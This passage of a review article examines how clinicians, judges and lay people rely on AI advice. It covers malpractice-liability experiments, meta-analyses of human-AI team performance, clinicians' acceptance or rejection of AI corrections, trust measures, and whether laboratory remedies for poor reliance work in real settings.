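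Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association has called for laws to shield doctors from liability when AI products harm patients. The association also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform. Disclosure could help doctors in court if it gave jurors error rates like those that made Bernstein's participants more lenient.

### When the AI recommends unusual treatment

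Legal scholars have also worried that doctors will reject good AI advice when it departs from standard care, because standard care is easier to defend. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, analysing answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on the medical experts they appoint.

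All participants read about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice | Physician's response | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
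|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups judged a physician more harshly for rejecting advice to give the standard dose than for accepting it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, they rated accepting and rejecting the advice similarly. In 2020, Tobia and colleagues had found the same pattern among American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

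The AI's support also made an unusual treatment easier to defend. American adults and German physicians rated a physician who gave a nonstandard dose as more reasonable if the AI had recommended that dose than if the AI had advised against it. German adults' ratings showed no measurable difference. A recommendation may have similarly protected bail judges from blame when they released borderline defendants.

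Participants here did not penalise physicians who rejected the AI's advice and gave standard care instead. Bernstein's radiologists did not have that defence, because they had missed a real abnormality. Fear of liability may therefore do more to make doctors act on an AI's warning about a scan than to make them try an unusual treatment it recommends. The ratings differed by less than a point, however, and participants did not have to decide whether the physician should pay damages.

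### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

A radiologist who contradicts a correct AI may face less risk of liability if they first read the scan without it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up to Bernstein's study, gave 282 people another case in which the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist found none. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only with the AI's result, and in the other, first without it and then with it. The share of participants who sided with the patient was 74.7% after one reading and 52.9% after two.

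The experiment cannot separate the effect of reading twice from the effect of reading first without the AI. Participants may have taken the extra reading as a sign of care, or the reading without the AI as a sign that the radiologist had not simply deferred to a machine. Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a medical journal, that practices face a trade-off because two readings take longer.

Reading a scan before seeing the AI's output looks better to jurors, but it may also make correct advice less useful. The veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the output rarely changed their answers afterwards. A hospital that adopts double reading to protect its doctors should therefore check whether they still take the second reading seriously.

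### How patients see doctors who consult AI

Doctors may also worry about what their patients think. LegalReader describes an experiment in which people rated doctors as less smart, honest and kind if the doctors were linked to AI. The participants were also less willing to book an appointment with these doctors, even if the doctors used AI only for office tasks. This gives doctors a reason to avoid AI, or not to mention it, however good its advice is.

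Patients' reactions can also depend on whether the AI agrees with the doctor. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* describes an experiment with 135 American adults who discussed everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking therapy, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant. When the assistant agreed, participants found the doctor's assessment more credible. When it disagreed, they perceived more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor lazier.

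These effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex human-like. Disagreement also created more uncertainty among those who believed machines are more accurate and objective than people. A real doctor the patient already knows might lose less credibility over one disagreement, and the stakes would be higher with cancer than with everyday stress.

The researchers suggest that doctors should tell a patient why the AI might be wrong, for example because its data came mostly from white Western patients and this patient has a different background. They expect this to make the doctor seem more engaged and the case seem less uncertain, but the experiment did not test whether it does.

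## What pooled studies show and where the evidence conflicts

Quiz players did better with AI teammates than either did alone, but radiologists gained almost nothing from an AI that outperformed most of them. Researchers use meta-analysis to combine the results of many such experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This lets them estimate the average effect and look for how the successes differ from the failures.

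The experiments measure different things, such as accuracy, speed or the quality of a text, so the researchers first convert each result into an effect size. They usually use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If people average 70 points alone and 75 with an AI, and the standard deviation is 10 points, g is about 0.5, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect.

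### Experiments from 2020 to mid-2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, those differences would be 6.4 and 2.3 points.

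| Results included | Person and AI together, compared with the better one alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks (choosing among fixed options) | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (open-ended work, such as writing) | +0.19 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

Only 34 of the effect sizes came from creation tasks. The average gain in those tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between creation and decision tasks probably is not. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two.

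One of the studies shows how much the person's own skill matters. It used the same interface, the same participant pool and an AI that was right 73% of the time for two tasks. People sorting bird images were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews also did better with the AI than alone, but they were right 69% of the time, less often than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

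Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. Some explanations may still work, because the average combines explanations that let people check an answer with ones that only make it sound convincing.

The overall figure of −0.23 is also a poor predictor for any particular system. The researchers estimate that about 98% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments, and the rest is due to chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the shortfall disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

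### Newer studies of generative AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI that classify or predict. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered only generative AI, such as LLMs, and included almost none of the same studies. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the data. By October 2026 they had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and the researchers plan to keep updating the results.

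The results were similar. People with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The shortfall is larger than in the earlier analysis, but the margins of error overlap, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the most unusual experiments. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a measure of the AI alone, so for the other 91% it is unclear whether people would have done better by copying the AI.

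People and AI did better by both standards when they handled different parts of a task. Gains over people working alone were larger in studies that used explanations, which seems to conflict with the 2024 result. But as Bansal and colleagues pointed out, explanations can raise accuracy just by making people follow a more accurate AI more often. Vaccaro and colleagues treat all these patterns as leads for further experiments, because studies that use explanations may differ from the others in many ways. Small experiments also reported larger gains than big ones, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

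Explanations may help people more when they also learn the correct answers. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback. When people saw explanations but got no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people had both, the pair did better than either alone (g = +0.30), although that gain could be due to chance. Without explanations, feedback made no measurable difference. Perhaps feedback teaches people which kinds of explanation tend to accompany correct answers. But only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none assigned it at random, so something else about those studies could explain the difference.

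### Clinicians who use language models

Doctors gain less from LLMs than the average gain from generative AI would suggest. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found a small improvement over working without an LLM (g = 0.20).

A second meta-analysis shows how poorly such an average predicts the result at another hospital. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only two studies whose diagnosis and management scores they could combine. Clinicians scored 4.9 percentage points higher on average with an LLM, but the prediction interval, the range in which the result of a similar new study would probably fall, ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Bokov and colleagues add that the 2026 meta-analyses of clinicians and LLMs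 carry a substantial risk of bias, including from unpublished results.

LLMs alone sometimes outperformed clinicians who used them. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomised trial, physicians with an LLM scored 27.5 points higher than those with conventional resources, but the LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

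HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* describes an analysis of 52 clinical studies of medical AI in general. The analysis also found that clinicians working with AI rarely outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more from AI than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the AI's output alongside the case than when they first made a judgment without it. The veterinary radiologists described earlier showed a small difference in the same direction.

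### Why beating the better one is hard

If an organisation could let the AI decide alone, the right test is whether people with AI advice do better than both people alone and the AI alone. If the law requires a human decision, the comparison with people working alone matters more.

The stricter test gets harder to pass as AI improves. Suppose a person working alone gets 70 of 100 cases right. Suppose they also respond to AI advice at the average rates in the ten datasets from *Beyond AI advice*, accepting 34% of the AI's corrections and keeping 80% of their own correct answers when the AI is wrong. The table shows how this person would do with three AI systems.

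| AI alone | Cases where it corrects the person | Cases where it misleads them | Person with its advice | Compared with the better one alone | Largest possible gain over the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15 | 15 | 72.1 | +2.1 | 15 |
| 80 | 20 | 10 | 74.8 | −5.2 | 10 |
| 90 | 25 | 5 | 77.5 | −12.5 | 5 |

A better AI helps this person more, but the person also falls further short of the AI's own accuracy. They have less to add too, because when the AI is right in 90 cases, they can correct at most five errors. The person's habits are the same in every row, so people working with an AI that outperforms them can fail the test even if they judge when to trust it as well as anyone else.

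Using the higher of the person's and the AI's measured scores as the baseline also makes that baseline slightly too high. Suppose the person, the AI and the two together all have a true accuracy of 70%, and chance typically moves each measured score by two points. The higher of the two individual scores will then average about 71%, so the combination will appear about one point worse on average.

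Medical Economics reports an argument that once AI is reliably better than physicians at a task, adding a physician tends to make the results worse. The last two rows fit that argument, but the effect of adding a physician depends on what the physician does with the advice.

### When a weaker person can still help

Someone less accurate than the AI can still improve on it if most of their overrides are right, according to a test that Campagner and colleagues derived.

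Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and the person in 60. They disagree in 40 cases, of which the AI is right in 30 and the person in 10. If the person overrides the AI 12 times and is right in 8 of them, 84 of the final answers are correct. If the person overrides it 20 times and is still right in only 8, 76 are correct. The person corrects eight of the AI's errors either way, but replaces 4 correct answers with wrong ones in the first case and 12 in the second.

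When the person is more accurate than the AI, the condition is reversed, and most of the answers they adopt from the AI have to be right.

Knowing only how accurate the person and the AI are overall is not enough to meet these conditions reliably. Campagner and colleagues cite a result by Peng and colleagues that rules based on overall accuracy alone generally cannot make the combination better than both the person and the AI working separately. The person needs some clue about the individual case, such as a symptom the AI was not given.

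Such clues often exist, because people and AI systems make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of several people and several AI systems gave the most accurate diagnoses, although only for written cases. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments often gives better results than either alone. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to arise when a person has to combine the judgments.

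### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven datasets in which clinicians answered, saw an AI's advice and answered again. The first four and last two columns of figures below are calculated from their counts of right and wrong answers. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | AI corrections accepted (RAIR) | Own correct answers kept (RSR) | Overrides that were right |
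|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76 | 80 | 77 | 16 | 91 | 46 |
| Heart traces | 59 | 70 | 66 | 41 | 86 | 41 |
| Bowel lesions that may bleed | 73 | 83 | 78 | 37 | 85 | 39 |
| Inflamed bowel lesions | 78 | 81 | 80 | 34 | 85 | 49 |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | 34 | 78 | 59 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 | 81 | 90 | 83 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 | 77 | 64 | 79 |

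Clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone in the last three tasks, where the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. They did not in the four tasks where the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and warn that a strong AI can make people too reliant on it to correct its errors.

The counts suggest instead that, in the four failures, most overrides were wrong because clinicians held on to their own mistakes. They accepted only 16% to 41% of the AI's corrections. They were seldom misled when the AI was wrong, and kept 85% to 91% of their own correct answers.

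The AI's corrections do not explain all the gains. In the ulcerative colitis task, clinicians gave 70 more correct answers after seeing the advice than before. Of these, 37 came from cases where the clinician's first answer and the AI's advice were both right or both wrong. Watching the video a second time may have helped as much as the advice did.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, analysed about 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies. Those studies supply every row of the table except the last. The researchers compared the odds of each kind of mistake with the odds of the matching success. Clinicians missed the AI's corrections about twice as often as they accepted them (a ratio of 2.00), but gave up correct answers because of wrong advice about a fifth as often as they rightly kept them (0.19).

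Results varied widely between the studies behind these averages. The ratio for missed corrections was 6.94 for knee scans but 0.20 for spinal X-rays, where clinicians accepted most corrections. About four fifths of the decisions came from the bowel study, so it largely determines the averages. Three of the four studies used a simulated AI whose accuracy the researchers set.

### How realistic the experiments are

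Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, reviewed recent studies for CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. They argue that researchers have largely neglected to reproduce realistic decisions. They also conclude that people need to engage with advice to rely on it well, but that engagement takes time. Researchers can pay participants to spend a minute on every answer, but a breast radiologist with more than 100 patients a day does not have that time.

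The participants are often unlike real users, too. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 7 used a simulated AI. Novices may have no firm opinion to defend, and they will not have to answer for the decision.

### Too little reliance or too much

Vaccaro and colleagues mention both over-reliance and under-reliance as possible reasons for the shortfall in their 2024 meta-analysis. But over-reliance alone cannot make people less accurate than a superior AI, because someone who accepted every answer would match the AI's accuracy. People fall below it only if they fail to use some of the AI's correct answers, so the shortfall of 0.54 in experiments where the AI was better is strong evidence that they did, for whatever reason.

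Evidence from professionals supports the same conclusion. In most of the seven tasks, clinicians rejected most of the AI's corrections, and most of the bail judges overrode a risk score in ways that increased misconduct. These clinicians and judges had opinions before they decided whether to follow the advice, or at least had the experience to form one quickly.

The strongest evidence of over-reliance comes from experiments in which people had no answer of their own, as with the film questions, or could not easily see what was wrong with the advice, as with the biased predictions about respiratory failure. In both experiments, the researchers deliberately supplied bad advice, so the results do not show how often people over-rely on AI in ordinary use.

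Researchers can also reach opposite conclusions from the same data, depending on whether they report rates or totals. The dermatology physicians who used CORA rejected correct advice at about the same rate as they followed wrong advice. Because CORA was usually right, they lost far more correct answers by rejecting its advice than by following it.

In the Oxford experiment with medical chatbots, some participants never received the right answer and others may not have noticed it, so the experiment fits neither description well.

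### Whether stated trust predicts behaviour

Raees and Papangelis conclude that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Most of the evidence supports this. Few of the radiologists who used CheXpert considered it inaccurate, yet on average they gave its evidence about a quarter of the proper weight. In the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues observed, three departments had similar attitudes to AI, but only one regularly investigated cases where the AI's conclusions differed from their own.

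Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment seems to contradict this, because doctors rejected more of the AI's correct diagnoses when they reported low trust. The results probably differ because these doctors rated their trust after every problem, so each rating reflected how the AI had just performed and came shortly before the next decision. A survey about AI in general measures an opinion that may have little to do with the case in front of the doctor.

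Even in that experiment, the trust ratings were better at predicting whether doctors would follow the AI's advice than whether they would be right to follow it. Doctors with high trust also accepted more wrong diagnoses. A hospital that raised trust could expect its doctors to follow the AI more often, but it would need to compare their decisions with the correct answers to know whether the decisions had improved.

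### Whether laboratory remedies work in the field

Attempts to improve how people rely on AI have a mixed record even in the laboratory. Raees and Papangelis found that they helped in 7 of the experiments they reviewed, made reliance worse in 5 and had no clear effect in 6. The same remedy can work differently for professionals. Explanations made online workers more likely to follow an AI in several experiments, but the radiologists who read knee scans agreed with the AI less when it highlighted parts of the image. They saw highlights on only half of the scans, though, and those scans may have been harder to read.

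None of the court, clinic and hospital studies described earlier tested a laboratory remedy on its own. Penda's red pop-up comes closest, since it interrupts clinicians much as cognitive forcing does. Clinicians resolved more of the alerts only after Penda sped up the software and began coaching its staff. An interruption may therefore do little unless people also have the time and a reason to act on it.

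Feedback may be the hardest remedy to apply outside experiments, because courts and hospitals often learn the correct answer late or never. Radiologists could get feedback from biopsies or follow-up scans, but mainly for patients someone thought worth investigating.

Short experiments also cannot show whether a remedy lasts. Emergency doctors' use of SHAKED fell by more than half in four weeks, which a single session of 30 questions could not have shown.

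Better decisions may not improve patients' health. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance rather than outcomes for patients or the health system. The Kenyan trial measured both, but found a clear improvement only in the clinicians' decisions.
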